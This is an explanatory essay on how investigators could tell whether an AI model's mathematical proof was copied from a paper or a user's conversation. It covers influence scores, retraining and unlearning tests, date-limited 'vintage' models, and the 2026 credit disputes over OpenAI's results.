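Influence scores clearly beat chance in these experiments, but the best evidence for them comes from large groups and contrasted queries, and a dispute about a proof usually involves one document and one output. The tests on facts are the closest comparison to such a dispute, because a fact may appear in only a dozen sentences, whereas a grammatical pattern can appear in thousands. Sindlinger and colleagues got their weakest results on facts. Even with the best method, about a quarter to a third of the top-ten sentences stated both names. If the results for papers are similar, a top rank is a good reason to read a paper but weak evidence that the model took its approach from it.

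A proposed approach may be even harder to check by retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues' design requires a target that a filter can isolate and that the model learns from particular examples. They chose grammatical patterns that seemed to meet both conditions, but the models still drew on many related sentences. A proof strategy is hard to filter for, and a model may have assembled it from several documents.

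The models were also very small. Sindlinger and colleagues' largest had 356 million parameters, and OLMo 2 32B's training data is about 800 times as large as theirs. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that training data affects small and large models in similar ways, which would make the results more widely useful. But the more abstract matches that Grosse and colleagues found in larger models could include more documents that merely share a theme with the query.

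Researchers can't repeat these experiments with research-level proofs, because models small enough to retrain hundreds of times can't produce them. School mathematics would be a practical compromise. To compare substitution with elimination, for example, researchers could train a second model without the examples of substitution, then check whether influence scores trace the full model's solutions by substitution to those examples.

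## Removing the source and asking the model again

Retraining a model without a document is the most direct test of whether the model copied an approach from it. An investigator can give the retrained model the same problem and see whether it still proposes the approach. Retraining can also check the document's influence score.

### How the experiment works

Take GPT-5's proof about parity checks and Alon's earlier paper. With the training data and enough computing power, an investigator could test the connection in five steps:

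1. Choose the source and describe its approach precisely enough for a judge to recognise it in other words.
2. Remove the paper from the training data, along with its paraphrases, translations and descendants (later papers, lecture notes and forum posts that took the argument from it).
3. Train a new model on the rest, or edit the existing model to make it forget. Also train a control model on data that lacks the same amount of unrelated text about combinatorics.
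4. Give each model the problem many times, with the same settings and no web access.
5. Have a judge who doesn't know which model wrote each answer count how many use the approach.

Suppose the original model and the control both use the approach in 40 of 200 answers, or 20%. If the model without the source uses it in 4 of 200, the rate falls by 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 24. This is strong evidence that the original model usually depended on something in the removed documents, but not that it depended on any particular one of them. If the removal was complete, the four remaining answers suggest that the model can occasionally find the approach without those documents.

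If the model without the source uses the approach in 36 of 200 answers, the rate has fallen by only 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 6. The original model would probably have proposed the approach in most cases even without the source. But a paraphrase of the source left in the training data would produce the same result, so the investigator should search the remaining data again before concluding that the model derived the approach independently. Both intervals account for random variation in the sampled answers, but not between training runs.

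The judge should also record how many answers solve the problem by any method. Suppose the original model solves it in 100 of 200 attempts. If the retrained model solves it in 95, mostly by other methods, it has lost one approach and kept its general ability. If it solves it in only 10, the removal probably took away something more basic, such as practice with polynomials modulo 2, and the fall from 40 to 4 is weak evidence of copying.

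### Grammar and facts without the examples

Misra and Mahowald (2024) ran this experiment on grammar in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*. They studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" normally precedes a singular noun. They trained small models on a 100-million-word corpus, with and without the 2,448 sentences in which they had detected the construction. A model passed a test item only if it preferred the correct phrase to all four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days", so guessing would score 6.25%. Average accuracy was about 70% with the sentences and 47% without them.

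The direct examples therefore helped, but the models learned a lot from other text. To find out which, Misra and Mahowald also removed related constructions, and added other text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Removing phrases that treat a plural as a single quantity, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way", made new examples of the construction much less likely. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" made almost no difference, although they look more like the construction. Similarly, if a model can still produce Alon's proof without Alon's paper, the documents that make this possible may not be the ones that most resemble the proof.

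Misra and Mahowald also checked whether an imperfect filter could explain the 47%. In a sample they labelled by hand, the filter had caught 17 of 18 examples. They assumed it had missed 300 in the whole corpus, and trained models on data containing 300 phrases in a scrambled order, such as "ninety whopping a pages". The models barely learned the scrambled order from so few examples, so a few hundred missed sentences probably didn't matter. An investigator tracing a proof could run a similar check by adding a few documents that use an invented method to the training data and seeing whether the model learns it.

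Patil and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of grammatical patterns by filtering 83 million words of Wikipedia. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on their method, reports that the filtering had little effect on the models' grammatical judgements. Both studies suggest that models can learn a pattern from text that gives only indirect evidence of it.

Oba and colleagues, in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), added sentences containing invented words to the training data instead of removing sentences. Some showed directly which pronoun a word takes, as in "[invented word] loves herself". In others, such as "[invented word] helping the child loves herself", the model had to infer which noun the pronoun referred to. The models learned from the direct examples but not from the indirect ones. An invented word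 appears nowhere else in the corpus, so this design avoids the problem of missed copies.

Sindlinger and colleagues ask whether models in the filtering studies had generalised or had only relied on words that often occur near each other. On Misra and Mahowald's test, simple models that predict each word from the previous one or three words scored 0%, so counts of short word sequences can't explain the 47%, though looser associations between words might.

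Two retraining studies from 2026, by Nadkarni and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues, did the same for facts. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, both studies found that removing or anonymising the names of people and places suppresses the learning of facts about them. Nadkarni and colleagues also found that sentences containing both of the names a fact connects don't fully explain how models learn it. In 2025, Christoph and colleagues found that models sometimes know facts for which no such sentence could be found, and attributed this to guesses based on common answers and to related facts.

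If a model still correctly says where an obscure person was born after the source is removed from its training data, it has either guessed or learned the fact from the remaining text, because it can't work out a birthplace by reasoning. If it still produces a proof, it could also have worked out the mathematics itself. The share of correct answers that survive the removal therefore has to be interpreted differently for facts and for approaches.

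### Models trained on text from before a date

It is difficult to find every paraphrase of a source and every text derived from it. Training a model only on text from before a discovery avoids this problem, because no version of the discovery existed yet. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to ignore what came later doesn't reliably remove that knowledge.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, propose similar tests using the helicopter, the photocopier and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. People call such models "vintage" language models.

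Their experiment was more modest. They showed vintage models a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some, but every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It must have worked this out from the examples, unless later text had leaked into its training data, but the step is tiny compared with a research proof.

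Failures are harder to interpret because vintage models are weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that talkie answered 36% of a set of difficult school science questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25%. A modern model with less than a third as many parameters scored 52%. If talkie fails to invent the photocopier, the likely reason is that it is bad at physics, so the failure is almost no evidence about whether a stronger model would need to read the patent.

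Successes are convincing only if no later text has leaked into the corpus, and usually some has. An earlier version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed his New Deal laws when asked who was president of the United States in 1936. The 13-billion-parameter version also has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus for anachronisms, but modern documents can have the wrong date, and old books can have new introductions and footnotes.

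Luo and colleagues traced how information about two later events, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, leaked into their own model, TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913. The library catalogue dated some journals by the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter. This is a serious problem for tests that use scientific discoveries, because scientists publish them in long-running journals.

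To measure leakage more broadly, Luo and colleagues asked five vintage models about 1,744 historical events between 1700 and 2025. In this table, the lower figure in each range counts only answers with the right year, and the higher one counts any answer that adds correct information about the event:

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
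| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2–1.2% | 0.0–0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0–0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM can hardly recall anything, so its failure to recall later events is not evidence that its training data contains none. Talkie recalls about half of the earlier events by the looser measure, and 0.9% of the later ones. If it recalled leaked events as well as earlier ones, about 1.7% of later events would have leaked into its training data. The true share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an earlier one and would then be harder to recall.

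Developers can also introduce later knowledge after pretraining. Levine and colleagues trained talkie using grades from Claude, a modern model, and after this training the earlier version wrote in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues instead took TypewriterLM's example responses from documents written before 1913, and allowed only common words such as "the" to be added.

The exact training cutoff matters too. GPT-1900 comes in several versions, and the standard one includes some data from after 1900, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* had extra training on physics texts from before 1905, according to its own card. Those texts could include Hendrik Lorentz's 1904 paper, which already contains the equations at the centre of special relativity. If a model trained on that paper derived the theory, it would have had much less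 left to discover than the name GPT-1900 suggests.

For a recent proof, an investigator would need a model with a recent training cutoff. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a separate version for each year from 2000 to 2024. Comparing the versions from just before and just after Alon's paper would show whether only the later one produces the proof. But the later version would also have trained on everything else published that year, and the largest of these models has 4 billion parameters, probably too few for either version to produce the proof.

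*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that date-limited tests provide stronger evidence of discovery than ordinary rediscovery does, and that unsolved problems provide the strongest. When testing a model on these, researchers should record the question, the available information and any human help before they know the result. The model could still borrow its method from a related paper, as in First Proof.

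### Making an existing model forget

Unlearning methods adjust a trained model so that it no longer produces certain knowledge. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Robert Yang proposes using them to test whether a model can discover a result. The researcher makes the model forget the "forget-closure" of a theorem or algorithm, which includes every statement or paraphrase of it, the lemmas that lead to it, and the chains of reasoning from which the model could reconstruct it. After checking that this knowledge is gone, the researcher gives the model only basic axioms and tools, asks for the result again, and checks the answer with a proof checker or hidden tests. Yang suggests starting with an algorithm such as Knuth–Morris–Pratt, which finds a phrase in a text efficiently, but reports no experiment.

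Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran a version of this test with 20 algorithms and three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. To remove an algorithm, they first trained each model on example refusals, then rewarded it for readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. They then asked the model for a program that solved a problem as fast as that algorithm would. The model could run code and revise failed attempts, and it had 128 tries per algorithm at each of three levels of help.

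Before unlearning, the two models that reason at length before answering could solve nearly all the problems. Afterwards, none of the three models recovered 9 of the 20 algorithms without a hint. These are some of the results for Google's Gemma-4-12B, which scored 82.2% on a mathematics competition before unlearning:

| Forgotten algorithm | Questions on which it revealed nothing | Solved without a hint | Solved with step-by-step hints | Mathematics score afterwards |
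|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (largest sum in a list) | 94.9% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 68.9% |
| Dijkstra (shortest route) | 73.8% | 88.3% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Prim (cheapest connected network) | 87.5% | 3.1% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (text search) | 98.5% | 0% | 85.9% | 66.7% |
| Strassen (fast matrix multiplication) | 94.0% | 0% | 88.3% | 71.1% |
| Inverse Burrows–Wheeler (undoing a step in text compression) | 97.0% | 0% | 48.4% | 45.6% |

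Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate without hints as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to invent the algorithms, since unlearning may leave some knowledge behind. But unlearning could also push the rate below what the models can do, because it rewards them for not mentioning an algorithm and so could stop them from proposing one they could work out. To reduce this risk, Zhao and colleagues left programming tasks out of the unlearning data. They also point out that hints restore much of the lost performance, which shows that the models can still write the program. But a hint supplies the idea, so this result doesn't show whether the models would have proposed it without one.

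In another experiment, they prevented four models from writing the tokens of an algorithm's name, without changing the models themselves. The average success rate fell by 23 percentage points, even though the models kept all their knowledge. A fall after unlearning could likewise mean that the model has lost its usual way of retrieving an algorithm rather than the algorithm itself. Yang cites work in which a little further training or the right prompt restored supposedly forgotten material.

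The results for Dijkstra and Prim suggest that leftover knowledge matters too. Both algorithms start from one point and repeatedly add the nearest new one, but Dijkstra measures distance from the start, while Prim measures it from the closest point already added. A model that knows one should need only a small change to get the other, yet Gemma recovered Dijkstra in 88% of attempts and Prim in 3%. Dijkstra was the least thoroughly forgotten of the 20 algorithms in all three models, which may explain part of the gap. Removing one algorithm but leaving such a similar one is less strict than Yang's proposal.

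Removing more can weaken the model's other abilities. Gemma's mathematics score fell from 82.2% to 45.6% after it had forgotten the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, so its failure to recover the algorithm may partly reflect a weaker ability to reason. The score after forgetting averaged 68% across all 20 algorithms.

A full forget-closure would also be too broad for tracing a source. For the parity-check proof, it would probably include the Chevalley–Warning theorem. An investigator should remove the documents that apply the theorem to this problem and keep the textbooks that teach it.

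Even careful unlearning may not produce the model that retraining without the source would have. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same four datasets in different orders, then made each model unlearn the same dataset. The models diverged within a few steps, and the loss of accuracy on school mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Material was usually hardest to unlearn when the model had trained on it last. For a simplified linear model, Yu and colleagues prove that the gap between two such models keeps growing, so they can't both match the same retrained model. The proof covers methods that use only the material to be forgotten, so it doesn't apply directly to the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who also trained on other material to preserve the models' skills.

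Retraining avoids these problems but costs too much for most disputes. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one pass over 4.6 trillion tokens with a model the size of OLMo 2 32B would take about 9 × 10²³ operations. On processors that sustain 400 trillion operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, a single run would take about 600,000 processor-hours and cost $1.2 million, and a frontier model would cost far more.

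A developer who has saved checkpoints and knows the order of the training data can reduce the computation by retraining from the last checkpoint before the source first appeared. If k copies are scattered at random, the first appears on average after 1/(k + 1) of the training. Starting there would save about half of the computation for a paper with one copy and about a tenth for a paper with nine. For a famous proof with hundreds of copies, the developer would have to start almost from the beginning.

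## Disputes over models whose training data is closed

Only the developer of a closed model can search its training data, compute influence scores or retrain it without a suspected source. Between August and October 2026, OpenAI published several sets of mathematical results, and some mathematicians recognised their own ideas in them. Their only evidence of where the ideas came from was the proofs, the dates and the company's answers. A proof can be correct wherever its approach came from, so these disputes can arise even when nobody doubts the mathematics.

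### Published papers behind two Astra results

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten results from Astra, then its next major model. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes earlier work that mathematicians found underlying two of the most exciting results.

One result in an OpenAI paper improved the best bound on how tightly equal-sized balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. The proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a co-author published in 2016, but OpenAI presented the argument as its own. Miller called this research misconduct.

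The other result was the first known group that is not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate it in a particular way. Astra's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom of TU Dresden, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in their paper, but criticized the company's publicity for leaving them out.

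OpenAI said in its announcement that nobody had made progress on the main result for any of the ten problems in at least a decade. The company later corrected this claim. It told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

The 2016 paper is enough to show who deserves credit for the sphere-packing argument, but not how Astra arrived at it. Astra could have learned the argument from that paper or from a later one that used it, read it while working, or derived it. The paper is old enough that all of these are possible. For the non-sofic group, the approach may be spread across several documents, so a removal test would have to remove the 2016 and 2019 papers separately and then together.

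OpenAI could test cheaply whether Astra read Miller's argument during the original session. It put the token cost of all ten results at $2,000, an average of $200 each. If that includes failed attempts, OpenAI could run the sphere-packing problem another 100 times for about $20,000, without access to outside documents, and count how many proofs use the argument. If none did, Astra had probably read it during the original session. If many did, Astra had either learned the argument in training or could derive it, and telling those apart would require a model trained without the argument.

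### Thom's ChatGPT conversations

Thom also wanted to know whether OpenAI had used his unpublished work. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) summarises his posts on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians. He and a colleague had spent months using ChatGPT to work on a related problem and on extensions of his research with Gábor Kun. Soon after the August announcement, he emailed Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck at OpenAI to ask whether these conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could read them while working on the proof. Sellke replied in one line that this had not happened.

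Thom argues that the reply addressed only direct access, and he now calls it dishonest. The Verge's *Mathematicians want proof OpenAI didn't use their work* reports that he also criticised the company's lack of transparency about where its training data comes from. He doesn't claim to have proof but has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial. As of 10 September, OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts.

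On 29 June, about a month before the announcement, Thom turned off the setting that lets OpenAI train on his conversations. The change may not have affected earlier conversations, so OpenAI could have had access to the material. Astra's choice of route also surprised Thom, because most researchers favoured methods based on quantum games over the approach he had taken with Kun.

The unusual route is weaker evidence than it seems that Astra drew on his conversations. Thom and Kun had published their approach, so Astra could have found it without them. People see only the attempts that succeed. Suppose 95% of solvers would start with quantum games and 5% with Thom's approach, but only Thom's approach leads to a proof. Every successful proof would then use it, whether or not the solver had seen his conversations. A model that can try many approaches for a few hundred dollars also has less reason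 than a human to start with the popular one.

Material that appears in the conversations but not in any paper would be much better evidence. Thom could list his unpublished lemmas, wrong turns and odd choices of notation, then look for them in Astra's proof. He should leave out anything ChatGPT suggested. ChatGPT and Astra come from the same company and probably share much of their training data, so both might produce the same lemma even if Astra never trained on the conversation.

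### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether the speed of a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had just proved a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

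These dates come from Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge have an Euler proof checked in Lean, a proof-checking language |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium problems have been solved, and sets its agents to work |
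| 5 September | The agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge announce their results |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |

Buckmaster and Alpöge had used several language models, including OpenAI's Codex. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a statement in which Buckmaster said they had put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on these sessions or had access to them. The company told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

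OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release, and that no one accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The agents could read a cached copy of the internet. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the agents had no live web access and nobody had looked at the pair's prompts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. The agents couldn't have read the pair's papers online, because they finished two days before the pair announced their results.

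But OpenAI also said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, although it thought this unlikely. De-identified data has had names and other personal details removed. As The Indian Express points out, removing these details doesn't necessarily remove the ideas, and OpenAI's exact process is not public.

On 9 September, the company went further in a statement to the New York Times, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine. It categorically denied that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex "over the last two months" could have affected the system, even through training. That period, which began around 9 July, includes the weeks just before the pair verified their Euler proof, but they had been working on the project for most of a year. The denial also doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts or any product other than Codex.

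The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI might know that no user data collected since early July had reached the model without knowing what older data had contributed. OpenAI didn't give this or any other reason for its denial, so outsiders can't check it. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that it is unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex under an enterprise agreement. This matters because OpenAI says it doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

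### How similar the fluid proofs are

Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their technique combines infinitely many well-behaved flows, called layers, into one that breaks down. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough, which the prize problem does not allow. Both teams found a way to keep it smooth.

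Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy was unusual, since most specialists used computer-assisted methods, but a shared published source explains why both teams used it. The European Mathematical Society (2026) says that OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to one by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites. Specialists looking for private influence should therefore compare how each proof makes the force smooth and ignore anything already in the published papers.

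OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". For the Euler equations, the theorems also differ, because only the pair's proof uses an outside force. Anyone who copied that proof would still have had to find a way to remove the force. This is good evidence that the agents didn't copy the whole proof, but they could still have borrowed one idea from it. For Navier–Stokes, the pair had only an unverified proof of an easier version, so the agents had no complete proof to copy from them.

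Information could also have reached OpenAI through people. According to Axios, Buckmaster asked whether the company had rushed to pursue a research direction that it learned about from the pair's work. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour prompted its effort. The blog post *A Modest Proposal* repeats another rumour, that OpenAI may have heard something about the pair's methods. Staff could then have passed on a hint in a prompt, which a search of the training data would miss.

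OpenAI says it assigned all four official versions of the problem, two of which include an outside force, to separate groups of agents. It therefore didn't need a tip to try the forced versions. But after the agents solved the unforced Euler problem, the company moved more of them to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It also used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups, including to the group that found the proof. Dated prompts would show whether staff began to favour the forced versions before the agents made progress on them. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts.

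### Keevash and manuscript 188

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Peter Keevash of Oxford found that manuscript 188 contained essentially the same solution as his unpublished work. His paper *The terminal leave in random greedy hypergraph matching* (2026) describes the problem and the overlap.

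Suppose we draw a line between every pair of n points, then repeatedly delete the three lines of a random triangle until no triangles remain. Keevash proved that about n^(3/2)/(2√2) lines are left. With 10,000 points, that is about 354,000 of the original 50 million.

He had discussed his ideas with ChatGPT since October 2025 and found the key to the solution in the last few weeks before he finished his paper. He writes that the similarity and timing seem "more than coincidental", and that training on his conversations may plausibly have helped OpenAI's model. He says he has no direct evidence and asks OpenAI to clarify whether its model used his work. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

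How much the similarity counts depends on which parts match. A short calculation gives the right answer without a proof. Stop the process when a fraction p of the lines remain. There are then about n²p/2 lines, each in about np² triangles. If what happened in different triangles were independent, each line would survive to the end with probability of about 1/√(2np²), which gives:

lines left ≈ (n²p/2) × 1/√(2np²) = n^(3/2)/(2√2)

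The fraction p cancels, so it doesn't matter when one stops. Many solvers would probably try this calculation, so a match on it is weak evidence. The difficult part is proving that small errors in the calculation don't grow out of control. Keevash does this by studying a random walk that moves from line to line through shared triangles. If manuscript 188 uses the same walk and bounds it in the same way, that match would be stronger evidence. But Keevash writes that he wanted to show how a human mathematician could naturally discover his main ideas. The more natural they are, the more likely a model would find them too.

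The timing could be evidence for or against copying. Keevash says the solution needed very little of the machinery he developed over the year, so the most recent conversations probably matter most. The model may have written its proof before some of them. OpenAI had already asked AGMAI, an independent group of nine mathematicians whose launch was announced on 21 September, for advice on releasing a large number of results. If the model wrote the key argument before Keevash first discussed it with ChatGPT, the argument can't have come from his conversations.

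Some coincidences are also likely in such a large release. If, for one problem in 50, a mathematician who used ChatGPT had independently found the same solution shortly beforehand, there would be about seven cases like Keevash's among the 372 problems, even without any training on private conversations. One in 50 is only a guess, but coincidence could explain several similar complaints, so they wouldn't prove that OpenAI's model had learned from users' conversations.

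### Records that could decide each case

| Dispute | Similarity | Timing | Rarity of the route | Access | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | Same central argument as a 2016 paper | Paper is ten years old | Unclear | Public paper | Log of what Astra read |
| Non-sofic group | Combines ideas from two papers | Papers from 2016 and 2019 | Less popular than quantum games | Public papers | Session transcript |
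| Thom's conversations | No comparison with unpublished parts yet | Began months before the result | Also in his published work | Possible before 29 June | Sources of Astra's training datasets |
| Navier–Stokes | Same published strategy, different Euler theorems | Pair's Euler proof was two weeks earlier | Unusual, but published | Drafts in Codex, and a rumour | Training-data cutoffs and dated prompts |
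| Keevash | Essentially the same proof for triangles | Nearly simultaneous | Partly a natural route | Conversations since October 2025 | Date the model first wrote the argument |

A dataset's lineage, the record of its sources, has to include text derived from conversations as well as the conversations themselves, because if another model had turned a user's draft into a practice problem, a search for the draft's wording might find nothing. Investigators also need to know which checkpoint wrote the proof. During the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI switched its agents to a further trained version of the model, so it would have to check the training data of both versions.

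A transcript can show how an idea developed. If an agent proposes the key step right after opening a paper that contains it, the agent probably took it from there. If the step appears only after many failed attempts that gradually approach it, the agent more likely derived it independently. If the step appears suddenly, the model may have remembered it from training or made a good guess.

### Mossel's proposal and its costs

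Mossel argues that nobody can properly test a claim that a model reasoned its way to a discovery unless the developer publishes four things:

- the exact code that trained the model;
- the full training dataset, in a searchable form;
- the model's architecture and parameters;
- the complete log of prompts and responses that led to the discovery.

With all four, outsiders could use every method that works on an open corpus. Mossel considers the data the most important and the transcript the easiest to obtain, since researchers can run their own experiments. He also asks for the context that a model carries over from earlier chats, and warns that hiding failed attempts makes a model look better than it is. He says IBM's Granite models are an exception to the usual secrecy because the company publishes their data, training procedure and parameters.

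The post *A Modest Proposal* asks only that mathematicians who use AI agents follow the standards of experimental science and explain in detail how they used the agents to get a result. Such an explanation would help identify a hint in a prompt, but it couldn't show what a model had learned in training.

Searching is fairly cheap, which weakens the objection that Mossel's proposal would cost too much. At Infini-gram's rates, one machine could index a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in about a month, using 140 terabytes of disk. The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion tokens, which a machine could index in about four and a half hours. Reading them at 300 tokens a minute would take a person some 3,600 working years. Repeating an experiment can cost far more. Bubeck estimated the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes effort at several million dollars, so running it 100 times to see how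 often the agents find the same proof would cost hundreds of millions.

Privacy is a more serious problem. If the training data includes users' conversations, publishing the data would make them public too. Checking whether OpenAI had used Thom, Buckmaster and Keevash's unfinished work would then expose that work. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) objects even to handing over 20 million conversations in a lawsuit. Removing names wouldn't be enough, since a specialist could recognise a colleague from an unpublished lemma.

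Companies also want to keep their methods from competitors. The mathematician Jim Portegies told Scientific American that commercial interest has led AI developers to "retreat behind closed doors". Google DeepMind, for example, took more than a year to publish the methods behind its AlphaProof system in a peer-reviewed journal. This objection is strongest for the training code and the model's parameters and much weaker for a transcript of one proof, although a transcript could reveal how a company coordinates its agents.

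### What a private audit could do

A company or an independent auditor could avoid most of these problems by searching the data privately and publishing only the answer. In Keevash's case, an audit might work like this:

1. Keevash gives the auditor his conversations and marks the ideas that were his, not ChatGPT's, with the date of each.
2. OpenAI identifies the checkpoint that wrote manuscript 188 and every dataset it trained on, including data from reinforcement learning.
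3. The auditor searches those datasets for distinctive phrases from the conversations and for the same ideas in other words. De-identified data no longer has Keevash's name on it, so the search has to rely on the content.
4. The auditor computes influence scores for any matches, along with a random sample of other documents on the same subject.
5. OpenAI runs an earlier checkpoint on the problem, from before the matching data entered training, and the auditor compares how often each version uses the key argument.

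An empty result in step 3 could mean that the search missed a match. To measure how often that happens, the auditor could take conversations known to be in the data, have experts paraphrase their ideas, and see how many of the originals the search finds from the paraphrases.

The comparison in step 5 can mislead too, because a later checkpoint is usually better at mathematics for many reasons. The auditor should also test both versions on similar problems that Keevash never discussed with ChatGPT. If the later version improves by 10 percentage points on those and by 60 on his problem, his conversations become a much more likely explanation. When a full run is too expensive, as with Navier–Stokes, the auditor could give each checkpoint a partial proof and measure the probability it assigns to the next key step.

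Outsiders would still have to trust that the company had supplied the right files. *Safety cases we can check together* makes this point about safety audits, where outsiders can't confirm that the inspected system is the one people use or that a transcript is complete. A company could help by publishing a cryptographic hash of each dataset, checkpoint and log when it creates them. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so an auditor could later check whether the company had edited its records, but couldn't use the hashes to find files the company had never listed.

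Mathematicians could run a limited test without the company's help. They could invent several definitions, use some only in accounts with the training setting on and others only in accounts with it off, and repeat each in many conversations. They could then check whether later models reproduce them. If a model reproduced a definition used only in accounts with the setting off, the setting would have failed. If it reproduced none of them, that would be weak evidence that the company had not trained on the conversations, because a model may not reproduce a definition it has trained on only a few times.

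AGMAI advises AI companies on how to present and release mathematical results. It has no power over their decisions, and auditing their training data is not part of its job. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says its members are unpaid and have agreed to no limits on their public statements beyond the obvious confidentiality requirements. An auditor of training data would need similar independence, as well as technical staff and access to the company's systems.

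Mathematicians may not be able to force a company to allow an audit. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, and the law student Audrey Im notes that trade secret law may not apply if sharing work with a chatbot counts as giving up its secrecy. The company's terms of service may also allow it to use what people type. A regulator could still act against a misleading promise about privacy, so the company's precise public denial might give a mathematician more legal leverage than the proof.
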